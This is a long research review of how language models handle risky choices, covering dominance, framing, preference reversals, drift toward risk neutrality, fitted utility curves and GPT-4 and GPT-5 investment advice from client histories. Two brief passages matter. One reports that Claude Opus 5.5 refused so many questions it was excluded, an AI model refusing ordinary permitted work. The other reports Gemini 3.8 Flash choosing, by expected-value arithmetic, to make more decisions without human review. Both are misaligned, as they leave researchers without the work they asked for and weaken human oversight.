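Models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo are still sensitive to wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' risky choices shift when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. The models could first read some of seven information cards, up to a limit that varied. Access to the cards narrowed the gap between the two framings in most models but rarely brought it within the 10-point threshold that the researchers had set in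 advance, and in two models the gap was larger at higher card limits. The result is relevant to dominance because, as Tversky and Kahneman argue, an agent whose choices change with the description is likely to choose dominated options too.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 with no choice history

Kim and colleagues ran two treatments without client data in the 2024 version of their study. In one, GPT-4 acted as a human decision maker. In the other, it made recommendations for a customer the prompt gave no information about. The human figures come from the 1,182 participants in Choi and colleagues' Dutch experiment.

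| | Sessions or people | Mean CCEI | Mean deviation index | Median β | Median ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 deciding | 300 | 0.998 | 0.106 | −0.104 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4 recommending | 100 | 1.000 | 0.144 | −0.055 | 0.690 |
| People deciding | 1,182 | 0.881 | 3.006 | 0.087 | 0.615 |

GPT-4 was about as risk-averse as the median participant and came much closer to maximising expected utility. If its errors came from misjudging the odds, its index of 0.106 would mean that it treated an even chance as, at most, a split of about 52.5% to 47.5%. The human mean of 3.006 would allow a split of up to 80% to 20%.

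The deviation index also limits how severe GPT-4's dominance violations could have been. A dominated purchase requires an index at least as large as the relative price gap between the two assets. In 95% of sessions, the index was at most 0.184 when GPT-4 decided and 0.222 when it recommended. In those sessions, GPT-4 cannot have made or recommended a dominated purchase in any round where one asset cost over 22.2% more than the other. The median human index of 2.711 is consistent with dominated purchases even when one asset costs three times as much as the other.

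In one reply, for example, GPT-4 put 60 points in asset A, which returned $0.8289 per point, and 40 in asset B, which returned $0.4405. That bought about 49.7 units of A and 17.6 of B. The purchase was not dominated, because GPT-4 bought more of the cheaper asset. An expected-utility maximiser with a ρ of about 0.61 would have bought the same amounts.

For the 2026 version, Kim and colleagues repeated the recommendation task with GPT-5, again without client data. They report in a footnote that the estimated β and ρ were both zero, so GPT-5 maximised expected return, which in this task means spending the whole budget on the cheaper asset. They also changed their description of the task between versions, so the shift from GPT-4's moderate caution may not be due to the model alone.

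Putting everything on the cheaper asset is never dominated, so it isn't wrong for every client, but it can suit a particular client badly. With a budget of 100 and prices of 2 for A and 5 for B, this policy buys 50 units of A and none of B, which gives an even chance of 50 or nothing. For a client with the median human preferences that Kim and colleagues estimate (β = 0.121, ρ = 0.451), that gamble has a certainty equivalent of about 12.7. The client's best purchase, about 35 units of A and 6 of B, has a certainty equivalent of about 17.

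Other recent models also lean towards expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave several models choices between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when it had the higher expected value, 3% when it had the lower, and 28% when the two were equal. The last figure suggests a mild preference for safety. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first two figures were 84% and 11%. The older GPT-4o mini took 54% of the gambles with the lower expected value. A gamble that might pay more than the sure amount is not dominated by it, so these figures measure attitudes to risk, not whether the models avoid dominated options.

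### One-token answers from twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without letting them reason before answering. Each prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model's next token, the smallest unit of text it produces, counted as its choice. For the seven models with public weights, they read the internal score of each label directly. For the five commercial models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they estimated probabilities mainly from repeated answers. None of the twelve was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem before replying.

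The researchers scored every model on six diagnostics, each running from 0 to 1.

| Diagnostic | Condition for a score of 1 | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability falls on the labels offered | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two copies of one asset are equally likely choices | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | An asset with a higher mean and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
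| Transitivity | A model that ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | A gradual path from a worse asset to a better one passes through indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a dominated third asset leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Buchanan and Foster conclude from the monotonicity scores that the models "uniformly respect stochastic dominance". However, they tested only mean-risk dominance, which does not guarantee stochastic dominance.

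The scoring is also lenient. A model passes a comparison if it gives the better asset the higher probability, even if the split is only 51% to 49%. The researchers averaged each comparison over both orders of presentation, so a model with a strong enough bias towards the first option could pick the worse asset every time it came first and still pass. They report that position decided the choice only when the two assets were identical or nearly identical, which makes this unlikely for pairs with a clear difference.

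The bias towards one label was extreme when the two assets were identical. Nine of the twelve models had a reflexivity score below 0.1, where the score is twice the share of probability on the less favoured label. On average, these nine therefore gave one of two identical assets less than 5% of the probability. This mistake does no harm, because both labels refer to the same asset.

The models also did poorly on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is not the same as the independence axiom of expected utility. The researchers added a third asset that was worse than both of the others and checked whether the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.122, close to the 0.125 that would result if the odds went from 3:1 to 45:1. The two original assets can keep the same ranking after such a shift, but the strength of the preference depends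 on an option that nobody should choose.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias causes part of this instability, because the models with the worst bias tended to show the largest shifts, but the link is weak in their own results. Gemma 2 treated identical assets fairly evenly, with a reflexivity score of 0.797, but scored only 0.327 on irrelevant alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on irrelevant alternatives.

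### Dominance that people fail to see

Tversky and Kahneman showed how much depends on presentation with a pair of lotteries. A marble drawn from a box determined the payoff, and the participants saw these two boxes:

| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of marbles in each box | 90% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Payoff in box A | $0 | +$45 | +$30 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Payoff in box B | $0 | +$45 | +$45 | −$10 | −$15 |

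Box B pays at least as much as box A for every colour, and all 88 participants chose it.

A second group of 124 saw the same lotteries after the researchers had merged the colours with equal payoffs. Box A offered a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. Box B offered a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. This time 58% chose box A, the dominated option. Box A appeared to have two ways to win and one to lose, while box B appeared to have one way to win and two to lose. A green marble won $30 in box A and lost $10 in box B, but green no longer stood for the same event in both boxes. One in ten participants would play the lottery they chose for real money.

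Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, used a method for producing pairs of lotteries in which one dominates the other. It starts from a lottery such as a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. Raising the prize from $12 to $14 on half of the 10% chance makes a better lottery. Lowering the prize from $96 to $90 on 5 percentage points of the 90% chance makes a worse one. The better lottery dominates the worse one because it dominates the starting lottery, which in turn dominates the worse one.

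| | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| As shown to participants | 5% $12, 5% $14, 90% $96 | 10% $12, 5% $90, 85% $96 |
| Chance of at least $14 | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of at least $90 | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of at least $96 | 90% | 85% |
| Expected value | $87.70 | $87.30 |

Of 100 undergraduates, 73 chose the worse lottery. Across four pairs built this way, the students chose the dominated lottery 70% of the time. Forty-one chose it in all four pairs, and nine never chose it. The same students also faced 12 choices in which the dominance was easy to see, because the two lotteries differed only in one prize or in the chance of a better prize. In these choices, they picked the dominated lottery only 4% of the time.

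Splitting the outcomes further makes the dominance in the table easy to see. The better lottery becomes 5% $12, 5% $14, 5% $96 and 85% $96, and the worse one becomes 5% $12, 5% $12, 5% $90 and 85% $96. Each part of the better lottery pays at least as much as the corresponding part of the worse one.

Birnbaum and Navarrete attribute the error to how people weigh the separate parts of a lottery. In the theory they favour, two small chances carry more weight than a single chance equal to their sum. Splitting the low prize in two therefore makes the better lottery look worse, and splitting the high prize makes the worse lottery look better. With parameters estimated in earlier research, the worse lottery's value under the theory was $63.23 and the better one's was $56.99. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory cannot explain the majority's choice, because they give a lottery the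 same value however its parts are split.

### The missing test on language models

No published experiment appears to have given recent language models disguised pairs of this kind, with either the original numbers or new ones. Models have so far been shown to avoid dominated options only in tests where the dominance is transparent. The budget tasks are among these tests, even though their prompts never mention dominance, because a chooser only has to see which asset is cheaper. To detect dominance in the disguised pairs, a chooser has to add up probabilities at several payoff levels.

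Research on related questions does not settle this one. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests reasoning models on the completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence axioms of expected utility. An agent that satisfies these axioms and prefers more money to less will never choose a dominated option. But a model can satisfy each axiom on the lotteries in a test and still choose the dominated option in a pair outside the test, where the dominance is disguised.

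The marble lotteries and the split gambles have been in print for decades, so a model trained on that literature could give the right answer from memory. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. According to the prompt, people still prefer one of them, for example 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chooses between a sure sum and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The lottery always pays the equivalent of 10, so a sure 8 or 5 in either currency is dominated. The exchange rate makes this obvious, so the design tests whether a model adopts the human bias described in the prompt, not whether it can find dominance in a more complicated lottery.

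Researchers can use the split-branch recipe to generate as many new pairs as they want. For example, a lottery with a 7% chance of $21, a 5% chance of $25 and an 88% chance of $143 dominates one with a 12% chance of $21, a 6% chance of $131 and an 82% chance of $143. Current models can easily do the arithmetic that shows this. It is less clear whether they would do it when asked only which lottery they prefer, and a model that must answer in one token cannot write out the arithmetic.

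Such a test would have to present each pair in both orders, because Buchanan and Foster found that position affects models' choices most when the options are nearly equal. The expected values in the new pair are $128.56 and $127.64, a difference of less than 1%. A model that always chose the first lottery would pick the dominated option half the time. Also showing the same pairs in fully split form would help distinguish whether a model failed to notice dominance or noticed it but didn't act on it.

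## Do language models act on one stable utility function?

Avoiding dominated options is only part of what expected utility requires. It also requires independence, which means that a component two gambles share cannot affect the choice between them. And since a utility function gives each gamble a single value, a chooser who has one must rank gambles the same way whether asked to price them or choose between them, and whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Language models have often failed both requirements, although recent ones do much better on numerical problems.

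A violation does not always reveal which requirement failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives the Allais paradox as an example. Most economists read the usual choices as a failure of independence. In 1986 Isaac Levi showed that someone who cannot compare some pairs of options could make the same choices without violating independence.

### Early models

In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* reported the Allais choices of text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model violated independence in the opposite direction to people. People tend to move towards the riskier option when the certain million is no longer available, so the opposite violation is to move towards the safer one. No utility function allows either pattern. In Gul's formula, a positive β can produce the human pattern and a negative β the reverse. The model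 did not simply repeat the well-known human answer, although the Allais problem had been in print for 70 years.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each. They began the work in 2023, so the newest models were from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 generation. Six questions tested the models' preferences and ten tested their beliefs, for example whether they neglect sample size.

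One preference question came from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first scenario, the chooser receives $1,000, then picks between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the chooser receives $2,000, then picks between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both scenarios, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first and gamble in the second, which is inconsistent with any utility function over final wealth.

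Newer and larger models gave human-like answers to the preference questions more often. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, the large Claude 3 Opus to four and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five. On the belief questions the trend went the other way, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, but they did not test this.

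Their definition of a rational answer is stricter than expected utility theory requires. In the example, they count only choosing the sure amount in both scenarios as rational. They class gambling both times as "other", although it is equally consistent and would suit someone who likes risk. Few answers from the four largest models fell into that class, so the definition makes little difference to the results.

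### When choices and prices disagree

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a different kind of inconsistency, called preference reversal. Suppose one bet gives an 80% chance of $10 and another a 25% chance of $32. Both have an expected value of $8. Many people choose the first, safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the second.

Suppose the prices are $7 for the safer bet and $9 for the riskier one. The riskier bet is then as good as $9, which is better than $7, which is as good as the safer bet. But the person chose the safer bet, so the ranking is circular. This is a more basic failure than the Allais pattern. It also rules out Gul's theory and rank-dependent utility, because they too give every gamble a single value.

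In 2026 a researcher repeated the test in 25,920 calls to four models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The test used 28 pairs of bets like the one above and eight pairs in which one bet dominated the other. Each call asked the model to choose between the two bets, price the first or price the second, without showing it its other answers. The researcher used three wordings and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, and ran each combination ten times.

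Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and let v be the probability that the safer bet gets the higher price, counting a tie as half. Then

inconsistency rate = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher, and the second covers choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and v is 0.35, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

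Noise alone can produce a high rate. A model that answered at random would have c = v = 0.5 and a rate of 50%. The researcher therefore also reported a lower bound, the least disagreement that the two sets of answers allow however one pairs them up. It equals the gap between c and v, which is 0.45 in the example and 0 for the random model. With the main wording, the averages across the four models were:

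| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose safer bet, priced riskier bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier bet, priced safer bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning made every model more consistent, but noise fell faster than systematic disagreement. The lower bound rose from about 71% of the total rate at the lowest reasoning setting to about 88% at the highest.

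Ties weaken this evidence somewhat. A risk-neutral model would price both bets in the example at $8. Then v is 0.5, and the inconsistency rate is 50% whichever bet the model chooses. If it always chooses the safer bet, the lower bound is also 50%. But expected utility theory allows an indifferent chooser to pick either bet. Some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal expected values, and the researcher treated prices within 25 cents as tied, so part of the 30.7% may come from models that were consistent.

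The rate of disagreement was low on the eight dominance checks, which fits the finding that models avoid dominated options when the dominance is easy to see. The disagreement arose mainly where one bet had the better odds and the other had the bigger prize. One explanation, which psychologists proposed for people, is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar prize, while a direct choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Longer answers explain only part of the improvement at high settings. The average visible reply grew from 47 to 452 tokens, but Gemini became more consistent even though its replies got slightly shorter.

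Models also have trouble keeping values consistent when no gamble is involved. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares two ways of asking a model about a user's preferences. The first is to ask for the most the user would pay for an item. The second is to show two items with prices and ask how much the second price must change to make the user indifferent. If the user would pay up to $80 for headphones that cost $60, and up to $100 for a speaker that costs $90, the speaker must become $10 cheaper. The models' answers to the two kinds of question are not consistent in this way. Both kinds concern someone else's preferences, so they are closer to an adviser's task than the bets are.

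### Reasoning models and conversational models

Training strongly affects how consistently a model chooses. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people and with a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. They used three basic pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether they were framed as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its answer.

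The models fell into two groups. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the payoff maximiser. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. Changes in order or framing and requests for explanation often altered the conversational models' answers but had little effect on the reasoning models. Neither group answered much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model's answers and the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

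Ge and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing different versions of the same open model. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, and its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. They found the same split in Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two types. Asking for mathematics in the prompt did not have the same effect, since most conversational models came closer to maximising payoffs when they had to give a one-sentence explanation than a mathematical one.

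The "DH gap" of the title is the difference between description and history. The researchers sometimes showed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead of stating the odds. Every leading model then moved away from payoff maximisation, the conversational models dramatically and the reasoning models moderately. Some movement is reasonable because a short history can misrepresent the odds. A 70% chance may produce 15 wins in 20, for example. But this doesn't explain why the conversational models moved so much further on the same kind of evidence. Most of the open models' reasoning versions also shifted a lot.

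### The move towards risk neutrality

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced the change across several generations of models. It offered each model a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. Tokens here are an invented currency, not units of text. The sure amount at which a model switches away from the gamble is its certainty equivalent.

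Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10, but the sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a model that gambles against a sure 9 and accepts a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5. That is as close to risk neutrality as this test can measure. The smaller models' estimates changed less regularly. Those for the smallest, the "nano" line, fell from 8.97 to 7.06 before also ending up near risk neutrality.

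The answers also became more stable. For four recent models, the researchers measured how far the certainty equivalent moved, in tokens, when they repeated the prompt or changed something irrelevant:

| | Same prompt repeated (standard deviation) | Order of options changed | Offers shown together or separately | Answer format changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
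| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. It is described as the most stable in one sentence of the paper, but that is a misreading of the table.

Opus 5's choices also depended more on whom the gamble was for. Its certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it played for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a human. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from 9.60 for itself to 7.76 for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 9.50 in all three cases. Choosing differently for different beneficiaries is consistent with maximising expected utility, since different people can have different utility functions. But it means a utility function measured on a model's own gambles may not predict its advice.

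Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while most of the other models stayed close to risk-neutral in almost all of them. The main exception was a teachers' pension fund choosing between a sure return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became cautious. In one reply, Opus 5 acknowledged that the risky fund had the higher expected return but chose the sure one, partly because a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them. That is an argument from concave utility, which an expected-utility maximiser could make, but a comparison of average returns leaves it out. The researchers also tested the later Opus 5.5, but it refused so many questions that they excluded it from the main analysis.

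### A preference or a procedure?

A model that multiplies payoffs by probabilities and picks the larger total makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with linear utility. It counts as one by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, because their theorem concerns choices and not how the chooser makes them. It is still unclear whether the same utility function predicts the model's choices when the question looks less like arithmetic.

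Mikaelson and colleagues suspect the newer models are following a procedure. Older models' answers were closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, by showing all the offers together or by letting the models reason in writing before answering.

But the older models could already calculate expected values. The researchers had two other AI models classify the written reasoning in 13,538 replies that went against expected value. For all but three of the models compared, at least 93% of these replies included an expected value, and it was rarely wrong. Several older models more often based their answer on the story in the scenario despite the calculation. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence is only suggestive, because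 written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produces a model's answer.

Models treat a range of goods as linear, which also suggests that they are following a procedure rather than acting on real preferences. One scenario offered an AI system a choice between making 34 of every 100 decisions without human review for certain and an even chance of making 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the second option averaged 45 and chose it. Someone with real preferences about autonomy, crop yields and money would probably not value every extra unit of each exactly as much as the last.

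The linear pattern also weakens as the sums grow. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. A chooser with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4% at every scale. A rising percentage is compatible with expected utility if the utility function bends more sharply at large amounts, but not with the straight line that one would infer from the token gambles.

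Stable answers do not require expected-value maximisation either. Models were cautious in scenarios where a low outcome triggered a definite disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, but rewording the prompt moved their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. Where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity and the model was still cautious, rewording moved the certainty equivalents by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that answers are stable when the scenario leads the model to settle on one rule, whatever that rule is.

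The shape of a model's apparent utility function can change depending on whether the model rates amounts of money separately or together. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* asked models to rate how good or bad various gains and losses would feel. When each amount had its own prompt, the ratings flattened out very quickly, following a power of the amount with an exponent between 0.01 and 0.37, where 1 would be a straight line. When two of the models rated the same amounts together, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The ratings also did not reliably explain the models' choices better than ordinary utility functions of money did.

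### The case that models have utilities

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

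where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more decisively a model chooses x over y, the further apart the two utilities are. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

This method uses choices without gambles to measure the utilities of the basic outcomes, so the researchers could check whether a lottery's fitted utility matched the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. There, the researchers compared the event's utility with the average over the possible candidates. Multiplying the numbers in a prompt cannot explain that result, because the prompts gave no probabilities.

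The method hides some instability. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent. Buchanan and Foster found that position has a strong effect when two options are close. The fitted utilities also matched the models' answers less closely on free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. On these, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

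Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, derived utility curves from decisions about work. They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. For every level of accumulated profit w, the researchers found the probability p that best separated the accepted contracts from the declined ones. At that threshold the model should be indifferent, so

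p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If the threshold at zero profit is 0.6, and u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −1.5. At zero profit, losing a dollar therefore lowers utility 1.5 times as much as gaining one raises it. Repeating this calculation at each level of profit gives the whole utility curve.

The models kept to their thresholds in nearly all decisions, and every curve showed risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates, which were too optimistic. They also cite the fact that every curve rises with profit as evidence of rationality, but any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees this, since the equation makes each step in utility a positive multiple of the one before. The evidence for rationality is that the models kept to their thresholds, and it is fairly weak because each model gave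 its probability and its decision in the same reply. Some of the caution may also have come from the prompt, in which models were told to maximise profit but also to decline any contract they were not confident of completing.

Buchanan and Foster fitted curves to the one-token choices of their 12 models. They assumed the utility function u(x) = x − βx² for a return of x per cent, where β measures risk aversion (and is unrelated to Gul's β). This gives an asset with mean return μ and standard deviation σ the value μ − β(σ² + μ²). All 12 estimates of β were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. The fitted function for Qwen 3 8B gives a higher value to an asset with a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% than to one with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. The functions for GPT-4o and Ministral 3 rank the two assets the other way round.

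These functions cannot be literally correct, because a quadratic utility function eventually turns down, which implies that more money is worse. The function fitted to Ministral 3 peaks at a return of about 44%, and returns that high would not be rare for the assets on offer, whose standard deviations went up to 55%. The fitted function is still a useful summary of how the model trades average return against spread.

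A fitted curve also means little if it predicts the choices badly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried many families of utility function on randomly generated pairs of lotteries and tested the best one on new pairs. It predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% of those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 70% and 75% for versions of these models without instruction training. For a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, it predicted 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues warn that earlier studies often interpreted such curves without first checking the fit.

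Even a nearly perfect fit may not determine the shape of the curve. In Ge and colleagues' data, one formula fitted the choices of both Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost perfectly, but the fitted curve implied a taste for risk in the first model and risk aversion in the second. Three basic pairs of gambles are too few to tell such curves apart.

### Why the older and newer findings differ

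Bini and colleagues found models becoming more human-like, while Mikaelson and colleagues found them approaching expected-value maximisation. Much of the difference comes from which models they tested. The newest in Bini and colleagues' study were large conversational models, and Ge and colleagues' paired comparisons suggest that mathematical training moves choices towards expected-value maximisation. Longer reasoning before each choice cannot fully explain the move towards risk neutrality, because it still appeared when Mikaelson and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning to compare generations of OpenAI's models. Newer models need not all change in the same direction, as Claude Opus 5 shows.

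The questions differ too. Bini and colleagues chose problems in which people are known to depart from expected utility. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances, so a risk-neutral chooser could find the better option with a single multiplication. Their gambles can show how cautious a model is, but not whether it commits an Allais violation, which appears only when the probabilities change. A model that maximised expected value would take the riskier option in both Allais menus, since $1.39 million beats $1 million in the first and $500,000 beats $110,000 in the second. The preference-reversal experiment did use unequal odds, and in it GPT-5.5 and the three other models often gave prices that disagreed with their choices.

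## What do models recommend when they are shown a client's past choices?

Models adapt their recommendations to a client's past choices, but the resulting advice is not always good. In the January 2024 version of Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4 partly adapted to its clients' risk tolerance, but its recommendations also became less consistent and included dominated portfolios for at least one client. In the April 2026 version, GPT-5 recommended dominated portfolios after seeing a single past choice, even though the clients in that experiment never made a dominated choice.

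### GPT-4 and 1,182 real clients

The clients in the 2024 version were the 1,182 participants in the Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues. For each client, GPT-4 received a table of 25 past rounds showing what a point in each asset returned and how the person had divided 100 points. The prompt then asked it to recommend the divisions that the customer would like most in 25 new rounds. These rounds were the same for every client, and GPT-4 had also faced them without client data, so differences between the rounds cannot explain differences in its recommendations.

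| | GPT-4, no client data | GPT-4, 25 past choices | Clients' own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCEI | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.881 |
| CCEI, 5th percentile | 0.999 | 0.778 | 0.596 |
| Mean deviation index | 0.144 | 0.849 | 3.006 |
| Median deviation index | 0.134 | 0.488 | 2.711 |
| Middle half of ρ estimates | 0.627 to 0.701 | 0.538 to 0.701 | 0.379 to 0.947 |
| Middle half of β estimates | −0.082 to −0.013 | −0.068 to 0.116 | −0.070 to 0.397 |

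The recommendations were still much closer to expected utility than the clients' past choices. The fall in the mean CCEI came from a minority of clients, since at least three quarters of the recommendation sets scored 1.000. The deviation index changed for many more clients. About three quarters of clients received recommendations with an index above 0.213, whereas 95% of the sessions without client data had an index of 0.222 or less.

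An adviser with a higher index may still be giving good advice, since the right advice for a disappointment-averse client departs from expected utility. But dominated recommendations and recommendations that contradict each other also raise the index, so the averages cannot show how common each kind of recommendation was. Kim and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4 recommended a dominated portfolio across the 1,182 clients.

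It is also hard to tell from these figures how well GPT-4 tailored its advice. The median ρ of its recommendations was 0.621, almost the same as the clients' 0.615, but a model that gave everyone identical advice could match that median. The spread is more informative, and the middle half of the ρ estimates for GPT-4's recommendations covered a range about twice as wide as when it saw no client data, but less than a third as wide as the clients' range. Some narrowing is reasonable, because estimates from 25 noisy choices exaggerate how much people differ.

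The mean values of ρ are further apart, at 0.605 for the recommendations and 3.259 for the clients, but a few extreme clients account for much of the gap. One client in 20 had an estimated ρ above 23, which means buying almost equal amounts of both assets whatever their prices. Among clients whose β and ρ were both in the middle half of the range, Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in mean ρ between the recommendations and the clients' choices.

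### A client who made dominated choices

Kim and colleagues give the example of one client, Subject 3237002, who made eight dominated choices in 25 rounds. After seeing this history, GPT-4 made four dominated recommendations in 25 new rounds.

In one of the four, a unit of A cost 0.0236, a unit of B cost 0.0143, and the budget was 1. GPT-4 recommended 33.02 units of A and 15.4 of B. In the prompt's terms, it put 78 points in A, which returned about $0.42 per point, and 22 in B, which returned about $0.70. Any allocation of more than about 62 points to A was dominated.

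| Portfolio | Units of A and B | Share of budget | Even chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's recommendation | 33.02 and 15.4 | 100% | $33.02 or $15.40 |
| The same amounts, swapped | 15.4 and 33.02 | 84% | $33.02 or $15.40 |
| Swapped, with the rest spent on B | 15.4 and 44.5 | 100% | $44.50 or $15.40 |
| Swapped, with the rest buying equal units of both | 19.7 and 37.3 | 100% | $37.30 or $19.70 |

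Swapping the amounts gives the same lottery and leaves 16% of the budget unspent. That money buys about 11.5 more units of B, which raises the better payoff by a third. A cautious client could instead buy 4.3 more units of each asset, which raises both payoffs.

The client's history probably caused this recommendation, because A cost 65% more than B, and without client data GPT-4 rarely if ever recommended a dominated portfolio at such a large price gap. The client and GPT-4 faced different budgets, so the drop from eight dominated choices to four dominated recommendations does not show that GPT-4 corrected half of the client's mistakes.

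### What GPT-4 learned from simulated clients

Real choices are noisy, so nobody knows exactly what a real client prefers. Kim and colleagues therefore also simulated clients whose preferences they knew. They took 100 people with moderate preferences from the Dutch data, estimated each person's β and ρ, and calculated what someone with exactly those preferences would buy from 175 random budgets. GPT-4 saw the first 1, 10, 25, 75 or all 175 of these purchases and made 25 new recommendations. The researchers then estimated the β and ρ that best fitted the recommendations and compared them with the true values, using the regression

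recovered value = α + γ × true value + error.

A slope γ of 1 would mean that the recommendations followed differences between clients one for one, while a slope of 0 would mean that they did not reflect those differences at all.

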